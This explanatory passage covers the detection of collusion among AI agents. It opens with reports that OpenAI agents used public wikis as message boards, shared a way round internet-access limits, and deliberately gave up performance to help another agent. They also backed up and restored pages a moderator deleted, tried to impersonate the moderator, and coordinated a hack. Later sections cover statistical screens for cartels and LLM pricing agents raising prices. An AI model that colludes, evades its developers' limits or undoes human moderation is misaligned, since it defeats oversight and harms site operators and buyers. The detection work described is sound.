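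*OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* describes agents that were answering research questions under time pressure, in several rounds, and used the wiki to pass answers to others that were still working. One post read "R3 confirmed, urgent status request for next cohort", where R3 meant the third round. The investigators report that at least one agent sacrificed some of its own performance to help another that had fallen behind. Agents also shared a way around OpenAI's limits on their internet access. The investigators call this collusion because the agents cooperated to gain an advantage that their developers had not intended. The investigators do not know whether the questions were part of the agents' training or a test of their abilities, and they acknowledge that they do not fully understand what the agents did.

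*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives a timeline. Agents made test edits on a related wiki on 11 May and reached DSEWiki on 24 May. A volunteer moderator noticed them on 2 June and began deleting their pages. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. They noticed the order in which the moderator was deleting pages and made backup copies. Their activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst at the start of July.

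*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Anyone can choose such a name, so the names alone did not show who was running the agents. The investigators also noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. OpenAI settled the question on 5 September by acknowledging that its agents had turned wiki sites into message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The company called this misalignment, meaning that the agents had failed to follow human intentions, but did not say when it had found out. On 16 September, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models.

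Volunteers kept finding sites besides DSEWiki where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the agents had tried a variety of places and methods. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes how OpenAI agents also used an unsanctioned message board in July to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days.

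### How a permutation test works

The investigators published their data, so others could try to measure the coordination. A natural tool is a permutation test, which compares the real records with many copies in which one feature, here the agents' names, is randomly shuffled.

Suppose agents A, B and C each edit the same page twice in one day.

| Time | 9:00 | 9:05 | 12:00 | 12:05 | 15:00 | 15:05 |
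|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | A | A | B | C | C | B |

If the agents are responding to one another, we might expect one agent's edits to come soon after another's. Three pairs of edits are less than ten minutes apart, and two of these pairs involve different agents.

To find out whether two is a lot, we keep the times fixed and shuffle the six names among them, which gives 90 possible arrangements.

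| Close pairs with different agents | Number of arrangements |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 36 |
| 3 | 48 |

Shuffling gives an average of 2.4 pairs out of three, or 80%, so the real result of two is slightly below average. The p-value is the share of arrangements that give a result at least as extreme as the real one. Here, 84 of the 90 arrangements produce two or more pairs with different agents, so p is 0.93 and we have no reason to think that the agents were following one another.

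A real log has too many arrangements to list, so researchers use a random sample of them, such as 2,000 shuffles. They usually count the real data as one more arrangement, so the smallest possible p-value with 2,000 shuffles is 1/2,001, or about 0.0005.

### A false alarm

Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, applied a test of this kind to the wiki's logs. The first run examined 2,286,667 pairs of edits made close together on the same page. Every pair involved two different agents. None of the 2,000 shuffles matched the real count, giving a p-value of about 0.0005. Because this result fit the investigators' account, it would have been easy to accept.

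Before the test began, the program had discarded every pair of edits by the same agent. That step makes sense when drawing a co-action network, which needs only links between different agents. But in a permutation test, it guarantees that the real data get a perfect score, so shuffled data can never score higher.

In the six-edit example, the same mistake would discard the two edits by A at 9:00 and 9:05, leaving two pairs, each with two different agents. Of the 90 arrangements, 60 would still match that perfect score. But with fifty pairs, each with an independent 80% chance of getting two different names, a shuffle would match the perfect score only about once in 70,000 tries. Any large log would therefore yield a very small p-value, even if the agents were unaware of one another. Murtuza caught the mistake only because the number of pairs with different agents equaled the total number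 of pairs.

### A miss

For the corrected test, Murtuza took every pair of edits to the same page within 24 hours, whoever had made them. The main version covered the 606 agents with at least five edits and left out eight general pages, such as the front page, that almost every visitor edits. Of the 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.55%) were edits by two different agents.

The share of pairs with different agents was significantly lower than in the shuffled logs, so agents followed their own edits more often than chance would predict. The test was two-sided, meaning it allowed for a departure from chance in either direction, and p was about 0.001, again the smallest value that 2,000 shuffles allow. Murtuza attributes the result to single agents building long pages of links over several edits in a row. The direction was the same when the test included only agents with at least ten edits, although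 the share fell from 94% to 79% because the busiest agents returned more often to their own pages.

But the agents were plainly coordinating. Murtuza classified 4,320 edits, nearly a third of the total, as communication between them. Someone who saw only the p-values would have accused the agents on worthless evidence after the first run, and might have cleared them after the second.

The corrected test missed the coordination partly because shuffling names leaves the times and places of the edits unchanged. If a hundred agents suddenly crowd onto one page, as they might when using it as a message board, the crowd also appears in every shuffled version, so the test cannot count it as unusual. To detect it, an investigator would have to shuffle the times instead, as some null models for social media accounts do, and allow for outside events that could have brought the agents there together.

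The test also had very little chance of producing a positive result. In the six-edit example, the highest possible count, three out of three, comes up in more than half of the arrangements, so no order of the names could have been evidence of coordination. If the 606 agents on the wiki had all been equally active, shuffling would have put the same name on both edits in only about 40 of the 27,162 pairs, but the real logs contained 3,110 such pairs. Ordinary editing sessions could easily hide a tendency for agents to answer one another. Murtuza warns that with so many agents of similar size, the test has limited power to detect moderate coordination.

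Murtuza also acknowledges that the shuffling scheme is simple. It scatters each agent's edits across the wiki, whereas an agent working alone would usually edit one page several times in a row. Real logs would therefore differ from the shuffled ones even if no agent had read another's posts. As an alternative for future work, Murtuza suggests the quadratic assignment procedure, which social scientists use for data about relationships. The procedure takes a table with a row and a column for each agent and reorders the rows and columns together, so that each agent keeps its pattern of contacts. An investigator could use it to check whether the agents that edited close together were also the ones that mentioned each other by name.

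The test is also harder because the agents chose their own names. Copies of a model often pick the same words, so two copies could both have signed themselves "OpenAIResearcher". If the data treated them as one agent, the test would count a reply from one to the other as an agent following its own edit. If an agent changed its name, the test would make the opposite error and count the agent following its own edit as a reply to another agent.

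### How the data misled the analysis

Several other faults distorted the results before any test began, including the effect of busy pages. The number of possible pairs on a page grows roughly with the square of the number of edits, so ten edits make 45 pairs and a thousand make 499,500. The wiki's front page alone had 2,327 edits from 342 agents. When Murtuza put the eight general pages back into the main test, the number of pairs rose from 27,162 to 556,513 and the share of pairs involving different agents rose to 95%. Those eight pages, out of 2,655, would then have dominated the result, although agents might well edit them without coordinating.

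Murtuza first excluded these pages from every analysis. But the front page was where the agents and the moderator fought most visibly, and where the agents left many of the messages that the investigators quote. The moderator restored it at least nine times. Murtuza therefore put the front page back into every analysis except those that busy pages would distort. This was a reasonable compromise, but the coordination test still excluded one of the places where the agents communicated most openly.

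The first version of the program also undercounted some labels because it gave each edit only one, using whichever rule matched first. An early rule labelled an edit "coordination" if a different agent had edited the same page in the previous 24 hours. That was true of 62% of edits, and four rarer labels, including one for restoring deleted material, had counts of zero. The program was then changed to allow several labels per edit, though other faults still kept some counts at zero. Despite its name, the "coordination" label shows only that two agents edited the same page within a day of each other.

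A search for messages between agents failed simply because it used the wrong words. Murtuza looked for ordinary words such as "message", "reply" and "contact", and found them in only 33 of 13,692 edits. The count stayed at 33 even after more than 3,000 further edits, including those on the front page, were added to the data. A sample of posts showed that the agents used other words, such as "relay", "cohort" and "confirmed", and searching for these raised the count to 4,320. Murtuza then checked 132 of the new matches, and all contained at least one of the stronger terms. This check gives some protection against false matches, but it does not show how many messages the search still missed.

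Other errors came from matching records across files. The file of deletions gave only a page's title, while the file of edits also put the wiki's name in front of it, so none of the 5,217 deletions matched a page until Murtuza corrected the names, after which 3,969 did. The program had also removed agents with few edits before looking for matches. Many agents that restored a deleted page might appear only once or twice, so this step removed the agents the analysis was trying to find. A separate fault discarded valid dates without warning if their format differed slightly from the rest.

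After these repairs, the count of restored pages was still zero because the program searched for an event type that the data did not contain. The investigators had marked restorations in another column. Murtuza could connect 62 of them to particular edits, made under 53 different names. A single moderator had made all the deletions, so these cases show many agents undoing one person's work, but not whether the agents had coordinated.

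Murtuza also used the repaired data to compare activity on each page in the week before and the week after a deletion. Pages received about 0.6 fewer edits on average in the second week, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷. Murtuza takes this to mean that deletions usually discouraged further editing. But the agents stopped posting almost completely on 22 June, so any page that the moderator deleted in the week before would have gone quiet anyway, and the tiny p-value doesn't rule out this explanation.

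### Murtuza's checklist

Murtuza turned these mistakes into eight recommendations for anyone who analyses the logs of many agents:

1. Choose the pairs to examine without using the agents' names.
2. Test for departures from chance in both directions, and report which direction the data favour.
3. Let each action carry several labels, and report which labels occur together.
4. Work out the labels on the complete data before removing any agents or pages.
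5. Look for pages that would dominate the count of pairs, and leave them out only where they would distort the result.
6. Treat automatic labels as clues, and have people read a sample, especially of the least reliable kind.
7. Look at actual matched records after joining files, and specify the format of dates.
8. Examine every column before concluding that the data lack some piece of information.

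Following the first recommendation would have prevented the false alarm, but following all eight would not have prevented the miss. An investigator also needs to know whether the test can detect the behaviour in question. They can check this by adding invented agents that pass answers to one another and seeing whether the test detects them, much as Antonakaki and Ioannidis added invented campaigns to real Telegram data.

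Murtuza does not claim that the figures apply beyond this incident. The analysis also leaves out several behaviours the investigators describe, including an attempt to impersonate the moderator.

### If the posts had been unreadable

Almost all the direct evidence of coordination came from reading the agents' messages. If the agents had used arbitrary names and written in a code that looked like random text, the moderator would still have noticed thousands of edits on a nearly abandoned site. The restored pages would have suggested that the agents had a use for them, and the sudden stop on 22 June would have suggested a single operator. An investigator could reasonably have concluded that somebody's automated agents had taken over the wiki.

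Showing that the agents were helping one another would have been much harder, because each might have been using the wiki as a private notebook. They could still have arrived at the same obscure site, since copies of a model can independently think of the same place, as they did in the simulated wiki game. Willison raises the possibility that training had taught the agents which wiki to use. The corrected permutation test would even have seemed to support the notebook explanation, because agents with private notebooks would mostly follow their own edits.

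To distinguish the two explanations, an investigator would need to know whether an agent's answers depended on what others had posted. The public data list edits, deletions and restorations, but not which agent read which page. If OpenAI kept records of what each agent opened and answered, it could check whether agents that opened another agent's page then did better on the question it covered. An agent that repeated a mistake from a page it had opened would be even better evidence, provided its model never makes that mistake on its own.

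## Screening prices and bids for collusion

The agents' posts on the wiki revealed what the permutation test missed, but a competition authority that suspects a cartel often has only a record of prices or bids to start with. Economists search such records with screens, which Abrantes-Metz and Bajari (2010) define as statistical tests designed to detect conspiracies to manipulate a market illegally. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) lists Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom among the countries whose authorities use screens.

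Much of the research concerns public procurement, where firms submit sealed bids for a contract and the lowest bid usually wins. Governments tend to publish the bids, which gives researchers good data but also lets cartel members check on one another. A cartel typically picks the winner in advance, and its other members submit higher "cover bids" so that the auction looks competitive.

### Stable prices and sudden breaks

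Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues (2006), in *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, found that the average price fell by 16% after a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed. The standard deviation, which measures how widely prices spread around their average, rose by more than 200%. They suggested that prices would also vary less under other cartels, and searched for pockets of unusually stable prices in retail gasoline. A cartel has good reason to keep its price steady, since its members have to agree on every change and may mistake a sudden cut for cheating.

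In an auction, the investigator can look at the spread of bids within each tender. Suppose four road builders bid for four contracts, each with a maximum price of 100.

| Tender | A | B | C | D | Gap between the two lowest bids | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 5 | 3.2% |
| 2 | 98 | 93 | 97 | 99 | 4 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 97 | 99 | 92 | 98 | 5 | 3.2% |
| 4 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 93 | 4 | 2.7% |

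The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the bids divided by their mean. It would have been 6.7% if the firms had bid 84, 85, 91 and 97 instead. The losing bids in the table are even closer together. In tender 1, the gap between the winning bid and the next lowest is five times the standard deviation of the losing bids, compared with a sixth in the alternative example. Ortner and colleagues report that the Swiss competition authority used both kinds of measure to launch an investigation of construction firms.

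Other screens test for structural breaks, which are sudden and lasting changes in the price level. A break may mean that a cartel has formed or collapsed, or that its members have started a price war. However, an honest firm competing against a cartel will also change its prices abruptly when the cartel's price war begins.

Low price variation is suspicious only if independent firms would normally set different prices, and firms using copies of the same model may not. The opening prices of Lee's Gemini agents, for example, did not vary. Breaks in prices are ambiguous too, because a vendor that updates its model can shift all its customers' prices on the same day. An investigator should compare the date of a break with the model's release history, and check whether sellers in unrelated markets who use the same model changed their prices at the same time.

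### Bids that costs do not explain

Firms' bids may also move together because their costs do. In 2003 the economists Bajari and Ye proposed two tests that allow for this. The investigator first estimates how each firm's bids depend on its costs:

b(i,t) = α(i) + β(i) z(i,t) + ε(i,t).

In this equation, b(i,t) is firm i's bid in tender t, and z(i,t) is an observable factor that affects its costs, such as the distance from its depot to the site. The remainder, ε(i,t), is the part of the bid that z(i,t) does not explain. The independence test checks whether two firms' remainders are correlated. If the firms are competing and their unobserved costs are unrelated, knowing that one firm bid unusually high should not help predict the other's bid. The exchangeability test checks whether β is the same for both firms, so that an extra ten kilometres raises their bids equally.

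*Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) applies both tests to a cartel whose members had written down their rules. From 1999 to March 2005, nearly all the road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino met every week to divide up contracts. Members controlled most of the local asphalt supply and could cut off anyone who broke the rules. The data cover 183 tenders from the cartel period and 40 from the following year. Imhof works at the Swiss competition authority.

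| | Pairs of firms flagged during the cartel | Pairs flagged afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Independence test | 17 of 103 | 4 of 47 |
| Exchangeability test | 34 of 103 | 14 of 26 |

The independence test missed 83% of the colluding pairs. The exchangeability test missed 67% and flagged a larger share of pairs after the cartel ended than while it was active. The post-cartel sample is small, so the false positive rates are uncertain, but the high miss rates are hard to dismiss.

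The cartel escaped detection because its rules followed costs. It favoured firms that were close to the site or had little other work. Each member had to calculate its own bid before the meeting, where the group adjusted the bids to protect the chosen winner. For example, every firm could calculate its competitive bid and then add 45%, the lowest of Imhof and colleagues' estimates of the overcharge. The bids would keep their order and their relationship to costs, and the parts that costs don't explain would be as unrelated to each other as before. Imhof and colleagues think simpler screens based on the spread of bids would probably have detected the cartel.

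For copies of a model, the independence test is likely to make the opposite error and flag firms that have had no contact. Two copies that read the same tender documents may both overestimate how much asphalt the job needs. If this shared error has a standard deviation of 3% of the bid, and firm-specific variation has a standard deviation of 2%, the correlation between the unexplained parts of their bids is 9 / (9 + 4) = 0.69. With 30 tenders, any correlation above about 0.36 would be significant at the usual 5% level. Even the tender's reference number might cause such a correlation, since Ezaki and colleagues found that a shared identifier could align a model's supposedly random choices.

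To correct for this, the investigator can give a fresh copy of the model the same tender and the same costs, with no information about rivals' past bids, and repeat this enough times to find its average bid. Subtracting that average from the firm's real bid removes the shared misjudgement, and the investigator can then test the remainders for correlation across firms. This works only if the investigator can obtain the model version and the prompt.

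A cartel of copies could easily pass the exchangeability test, because copies with similar prompts respond to costs in the same way whether or not they are colluding. The test might also wrongly flag two honest firms that use models from different vendors.

### The missing bids

In the bid table, no losing bid comes within 4% of a winning one. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2018), in *Data Driven Regulation*, found a similar gap in about 90,000 auctions held by Japan's ministry of infrastructure between 2001 and 2006. For each bid they calculated

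Δ = (own bid − lowest rival bid) / maximum price,

which is negative for the winner and positive for the losers. In tender 1, Δ is −5% for firm A and +5% for firm B. With a median of ten bidders per auction, there should have been many narrow wins and defeats, but very few values of Δ were close to zero.

The gap is suspicious because the winners could have charged more. Let D(r) be the share of auctions that a firm would have won if it had raised all its bids by a fraction r and its rivals' bids had stayed the same. A firm with bid b and cost c that is maximising its own profit must not gain by such an increase:

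(b(1 + r) − c) D(r) ≤ (b − c) D(0).

A firm's costs stay the same when it raises its bid by 4%, so its profit on each contract increases by at least 4%. The inequality therefore requires D(r) to be at most D(0) / (1 + r), whatever the firm's costs. A competitive firm that raised its bids by 4% would lose at least 3.8% of its contracts. In the table, winning bids of 92 and 93 would rise to 95.7 and 96.7, still below the next bid of 97, so the firms would lose no contracts. This pattern could occur by chance in four tenders, but not over thousands of auctions.

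This argument holds even if firms' costs are correlated, and regardless of what firms know about one another. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) note in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* that only extreme forms of the pattern rule out competition. The draft also offers evidence that the gap is connected with cartels. The gap almost disappeared among bids below 80% of the maximum price, which suggests that rounding did not cause it. Japan's competition authority had investigated four groups of firms in the data, and in three of them the gap vanished after the investigation began. The exception was a group of concrete suppliers that, according to court documents, kept colluding for a time.

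It is less clear why a cartel would leave the gap. It may want to ensure that the chosen firm wins, or to avoid close bids because authorities look for them. *Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) describes other evidence that winners and losers had fixed roles. In some Japanese auctions, all firms bid again if every bid exceeded a secret maximum price. The lowest bidder in the first round was also lowest in the second more than 95% of the time, even when the two lowest bids had been almost tied. The second- and third-lowest bidders swapped places about half the time.

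The missing-bids test allows bids to be correlated, so a shared model does not by itself invalidate it. Its weak point is the assumption that a competitive bidder maximises its profit, which a language model may habitually fail to do. If several copies round every bid to a multiple of five, no losing bid will fall one to four points above the winner's, even though nobody arranged the gap. As in Japan, the investigator can check whether the gap appears at every price level.

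The same firm can also win repeated rounds of bidding without collusion. If two copies of an agent both cut their first bids by 5%, bids of 100.0 and 100.1 become 95.0 and about 95.1, and the same firm wins again. This habit would also keep the second and third bidders in order, so it is more suspicious when the winner stays the same but the losers swap places, as in Japan.

### Safe tests and cartels that adapt

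In an FTC presentation on their variance screen, Abrantes-Metz and colleagues said a good screen should produce few false positives and false negatives and be costly to evade even when firms know about it. Ortner and colleagues show that a badly chosen screen can help a cartel discipline its members.

Suppose several firms would like to charge the maximum price but are too impatient to resist undercutting one another. The authority announces that it will investigate all of them if the winning bid shifts abruptly to a new level and stays there. The firms can now adopt a rule that if anyone undercuts, everyone will bid at cost from then on. The resulting fall in price would trigger the investigation, and every firm would face a heavy penalty. This threat deters undercutting, so the screen lets the firms sustain a cartel that would otherwise have failed.

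Ortner and colleagues propose safe tests as a remedy. A test is asymptotically safe if its chance of flagging a competitive firm shrinks to zero as the data grow. This must hold in every economic environment the authority considers possible, even if all the firm's rivals are colluding. A firm is competitive if, in each auction, it makes the bid that is best for its own profit, given what it knows and how the others behave.

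A firm that leaves a cartel and starts competing will almost certainly pass such a test, whatever its former partners do, so the cartel cannot threaten it with the authority's penalty. Members who stay must also pass, which limits the bids they can make. Given enough data, the test cannot make collusion noticeably more profitable and may make it less profitable. In one of Ortner and colleagues' examples, two firms with equal costs would ideally both bid the maximum price. A test for close bids sometimes forces them to accept lower prices, and for some levels of patience the reduced profits are too small to keep the firms colluding.

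Cartels can still survive by adapting. In a field experiment in Japan, Kawai and Nakabayashi showed suspected firms evidence of bid rigging. The firms changed their bids so that the test no longer flagged them, but they appear to have gone on colluding. An authority can make evasion harder by combining tests. A cartel that spreads out its bids so that they don't look too close may leave the gap that the missing-bids test detects. If both tests are safe, flagging a firm that fails either one is safe too.

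Many familiar screens are not safe, because an honest firm can fail them. For example, an honest firm bidding against a cartel may respond to costs differently from the cartel's members, and so fail the exchangeability test. The independence test is safe if, as Bajari and Ye assume, firms' costs are unrelated once observable factors are accounted for, because a firm that communicates with nobody then has no reason to bid in step with anyone. But copies of a model can bid in step without communicating, so they can fail this test without colluding.

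The close-bids test implicitly assumes that preparing a bid is costly. A competitive firm needs enough profit on each win to recover the cost of preparing its bids, so if it repeatedly loses by a very small margin, it should want to cut its bid slightly and win. If preparing a bid costs at least κ and a near miss means losing by no more than d, a competitive firm should expect near misses in at most d/κ of its auctions. Ortner and colleagues cite estimates that preparing a bid for Californian highway work costs 2.2% to 3.9% of the project's estimated cost. With κ at 3% and d at 0.3%, the limit is 10% of auctions. If an AI agent reduced κ to 0.1%, the limit would be 300%, and the test could no longer detect collusion because no firm could exceed that limit.

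Language model agents also do not always fit the definition of a competitive firm. Some of Lee's Gemini agents held a price too high even for a cartel, so they would fail a test of whether they were maximising their own profit even if they were ignoring their rivals. When an agent fails a safe test, the investigator still has to rerun the agent to see whether it makes the same mistake regardless of what its rivals do.

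### Screens trained on known cartels

Researchers can also calculate many screens and let a program learn which combinations distinguish cartels from competitors. Huber and Imhof did this in 2019, using methods that included averaging the predictions of decision trees and neural networks. They studied only cartels that included every bidder. In *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020), Wallimann, Imhof and Huber point out that honest bidders outside the cartel distort the pattern of bids, so a screen calculated from the whole tender works less well.

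*Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (Imhof and Wallimann, 2021) calculated screens for groups of firms within each tender and classified 90% of the groups correctly, using Swiss, Japanese and Italian data. That figure doesn't separate missed cartels from false accusations. If half the groups were collusive, a program could score 90% by misclassifying 10% of the collusive groups and 10% of the honest ones, or by catching every cartel and wrongly flagging 20% of the honest groups. An authority that mostly examines honest firms would much prefer the first program because it wrongly flags half as many of them.

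Investigators can also choose which groups of firms to examine by mapping which firms bid against one another. *A network approach to cartel detection in public auction markets* (2019) searched nearly 150,000 contracts in the Republic of Georgia for groups of firms that interacted closely and mostly with one another. These groups had higher prices, were less likely to sue each other and were more likely to show low variation in their bids.

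In Imhof and Wallimann's study, the most useful predictors were the variance and uniformity of the bids, both of which a shared model is likely to change. A program trained on human bidders could therefore easily mistake independent copies of one model for a cartel. To fix this, its training data would need examples of copies bidding independently, not more examples of human cartels.

### Landlords with the same software

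Landlords who set rents with the same software are the closest human counterpart to sellers who run copies of one model. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) studied apartment buildings in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, pricing software recommended rents for about a quarter of these buildings. The two main products were RealPage's YieldStar and its rival LRO, until RealPage bought LRO in December 2017.

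The software could raise rents in two ways. It might help each landlord respond faster to demand, which Calder-Wang and Kim call responsive pricing. Or it might recommend the rents that maximise its users' combined profit, which they call coordination whether or not anyone agreed to it. In either case, when demand is strong, users would charge more and have more empty apartments than other landlords. In a recession, users would cut rents quickly and fill their buildings under responsive pricing, but keep rents high under coordination.

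During the recession of 2008 to 2010, users of the software charged lower rents and filled more apartments than comparable landlords, which is strong evidence of responsive pricing. In the recovery they charged higher rents and had more vacancies, but either responsive pricing or collusion could have caused this.

Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods. If the software only makes landlords more responsive, rents and occupancy should move in the same direction as more buildings adopt it, but if it coordinates prices, rents should rise and occupancy should fall. They found the second pattern among users of the same product, while the spread of the rival product had no significant effect. Higher costs in neighbourhoods with many users could have produced the same result, so they also ran a more demanding test.

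That test begins with an estimate of demand in ten cities. A 1% increase in rent at the median building reduces demand for it by about 3.3%, but if all the apartment buildings in the data raised their rents by 1%, demand would fall by only 1.3%. Calder-Wang and Kim use these responses to calculate the markup each landlord would choose if it maximised its own profit, and the markup it would choose if users of the same software maximised their joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two estimates of the building's costs.

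The test then uses a variable that should affect the markup but not the costs, such as the number of similar buildings competing nearby. The estimated costs should not vary with that number if the assumed markup is right, but if it is wrong, the error ends up in the cost estimates and makes them appear to change with the amount of competition. Before the merger, the data favoured joint profit maximisation among YieldStar's users (test statistic 2.93) and among LRO's users (2.67), where values above 1.96 are significant. There was no significant evidence of coordination between users of the two products. After the merger, the test could not distinguish full coordination from competition among the combined customers, perhaps because RealPage continued to run the products separately.

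Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing added about $25 a month to the average rent in 2019. Across 4.2 million apartments, that is about $1.26 billion a year, though the paper gives $1.5 billion. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue in PYMNTS that a fixed number of apartments can explain why the effect per apartment is so small. When most buildings are nearly full, tenants already have few alternatives, so landlords gain little by coordinating.

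The test compares only two explanations, and the one that fits better may still be wrong. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* that sharing information can change prices even if every landlord continues to compete. In this preliminary draft, they propose a way to find which costs would be consistent with competition, whatever information the landlords share.

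A simpler explanation is that the software makes the same mistake for everyone. Calder-Wang and Kim note that a poorly designed program could underestimate how readily tenants leave when rents rise, or ignore how competing landlords react. Rents would then be too high even though no one had designed the software to coordinate. Similarly, a language model could habitually add too large a markup. Sellers using that model would then resemble one another more than they resembled sellers using a different one. An effect found within one product but not across products could therefore come from either coordination or a shared error.

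The neighbourhood comparison is more useful here. A fixed mistake should raise a seller's price even when no rival uses the model, and that effect should not grow much when rivals adopt it too. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a study of German petrol stations in which prices rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms in two-station markets, but not where a station had no competitor. A program that set prices too high should have raised them in both. An investigator of the four sellers could look for similar markets where one, two or three sellers use the same model. If the price is already high with one, a fixed mistake is the likely cause. If it rises as more sellers use the model, the agents are probably affecting one another, although a model that learns from its users' sales could also make larger mistakes when many of them change their prices at once.

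## Judging AI pricing agents by their prices

To compare markets where one, two or three sellers use the same model, an investigator needs a scale for how high a price is. Economists usually build one from two benchmarks, which they calculate from costs and demand: the competitive price, where each seller maximises its own profit in a single round, and the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit. The collusion index places the sellers' average profit between the profits at these two prices:

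collusion index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The profit index is 0 for sellers that compete and 1 for a perfect cartel. In Lee's market of four sellers, each firm earns 0.0815 per round at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.2011 at the monopoly price of 2.05. If all four charge 1.75, each sells 0.229 units at a margin of 0.75 and earns 0.1717. The index is then (0.1717 − 0.0815) / (0.2011 − 0.0815) = 0.75.

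| Price all four charge | Profit per firm | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 | 0.035 | −0.39 |
| 1.33 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 1.55 | 0.132 | 0.42 |
| 1.75 | 0.172 | 0.75 |
| 2.05 | 0.201 | 1 |
| 2.50 | 0.132 | 0.42 |
| 3.00 | 0.034 | −0.40 |

The index measures profit, so it falls once prices rise above the monopoly level and buyers leave. Four sellers charging 2.50 get the same score as four charging 1.55, and a price of 3.00 scores as low as a price war would. Lee also reports a price index, which applies the same formula to prices and gives 2.31 for a price of 3.00.

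Researchers set the costs and demand in a simulation, so they know both. An authority has to estimate them, and an error in either changes the benchmarks.

### Evidence that algorithms raise prices

Most later experiments build on *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, a 2020 paper in which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested Q-learning algorithms. Each algorithm keeps a table of the profit it expects from each price in each situation. It usually charges the price with the highest entry, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the entry for the price it has just charged. Two such algorithms raised their profit above the competitive level by about 85% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit. The figure was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When one algorithm cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the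 high price, although nobody had programmed them to punish price cuts.

The algorithms learned slowly. Calvano and colleagues considered training finished only when the algorithms' preferred prices had not changed for 100,000 rounds, which would take 274 years at one price a day.

The best-known evidence from a real market is the study of German petrol stations mentioned earlier, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024). They did not know which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. Where two stations competed, margins rose only after both had adopted software. This again suggests that the algorithms were affecting one another, not simply overcharging, though the data do not show how.

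Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put language models into the same kind of market in their 2024 paper *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Two agents running GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds, with short notes they had written to themselves and instructions to maximise long-run profit. They raised prices above the competitive level within a few dozen rounds, although nobody had told them to coordinate. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt affected how high prices went.

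When all four sellers in a market ran the same model, Lee found an average index of 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. Half of the DeepSeek markets settled near the competitive price and half between 1.6 and 2.2. Despite their negative index, the GPT agents were not competing. Their average price was 2.62, and none of their 20 markets settled. They tended to stay close to their rivals' prices without calculating profits, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. Buyers in the all-GPT and all-Gemini markets were worse off on average than they would have been under a monopoly. Lee used each company's cheapest model with reasoning at its lowest setting, so the ranking may not apply to stronger models.

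### Patience, information and the number of sellers

Whether high prices can last depends partly on how much the sellers care about the future. As described earlier, a seller in Lee's market that undercuts the monopoly price can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 for one round. If its rivals responded by competing forever, it would earn 0.08 in every later round. Let δ be the value it puts on a unit of profit in the next round, relative to a unit now. It does better to keep its price high if

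δ ≥ (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08) = 0.54.

If the rivals had only a 50% chance of noticing the cut, the threshold would rise to 0.70. Sellers should therefore find it harder to keep prices high if one of them is impatient or cannot see what the others charge.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested these predictions with agents running a small open model from DeepSeek. The prompt set each agent's δ to either 0.95 (patient) or 0 (impatient). Two patient agents settled at 1.80 on average, 22% above the two-seller competitive price of 1.47. The average price was 1.62 when one agent was impatient, and 1.58 when both were patient but one could not see its rival's past prices. Two impatient agents charged the competitive price.

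Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient sellers. They report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, and conclude that collusion breaks down as sellers are added. However, they compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers. Under their demand formula, the competitive price falls as more sellers enter, while the monopoly price rises.

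| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Increase over competitive price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% | 0.36 |

When prices are measured against the right benchmarks, adding sellers weakened collusion, but by much less than the published percentages suggest. Three sellers reached the monopoly price exactly, and four raised prices by about as much as two did. With five sellers, prices never settled but stayed well above the competitive price. The index for five is approximate because the study reports only the lowest price in the last round.

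In a check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, measuring collusion by price and by profit gave opposite results. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, far above the monopoly price, so their profit index was only about 0.14. When one of them was impatient, the price fell to 2.00 and the index rose to about 0.96. Keppo and colleagues count this as weaker collusion because the price fell. Buyers did pay less, but the sellers came much closer to the profit of a perfect cartel.

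### Whether mixing models helps

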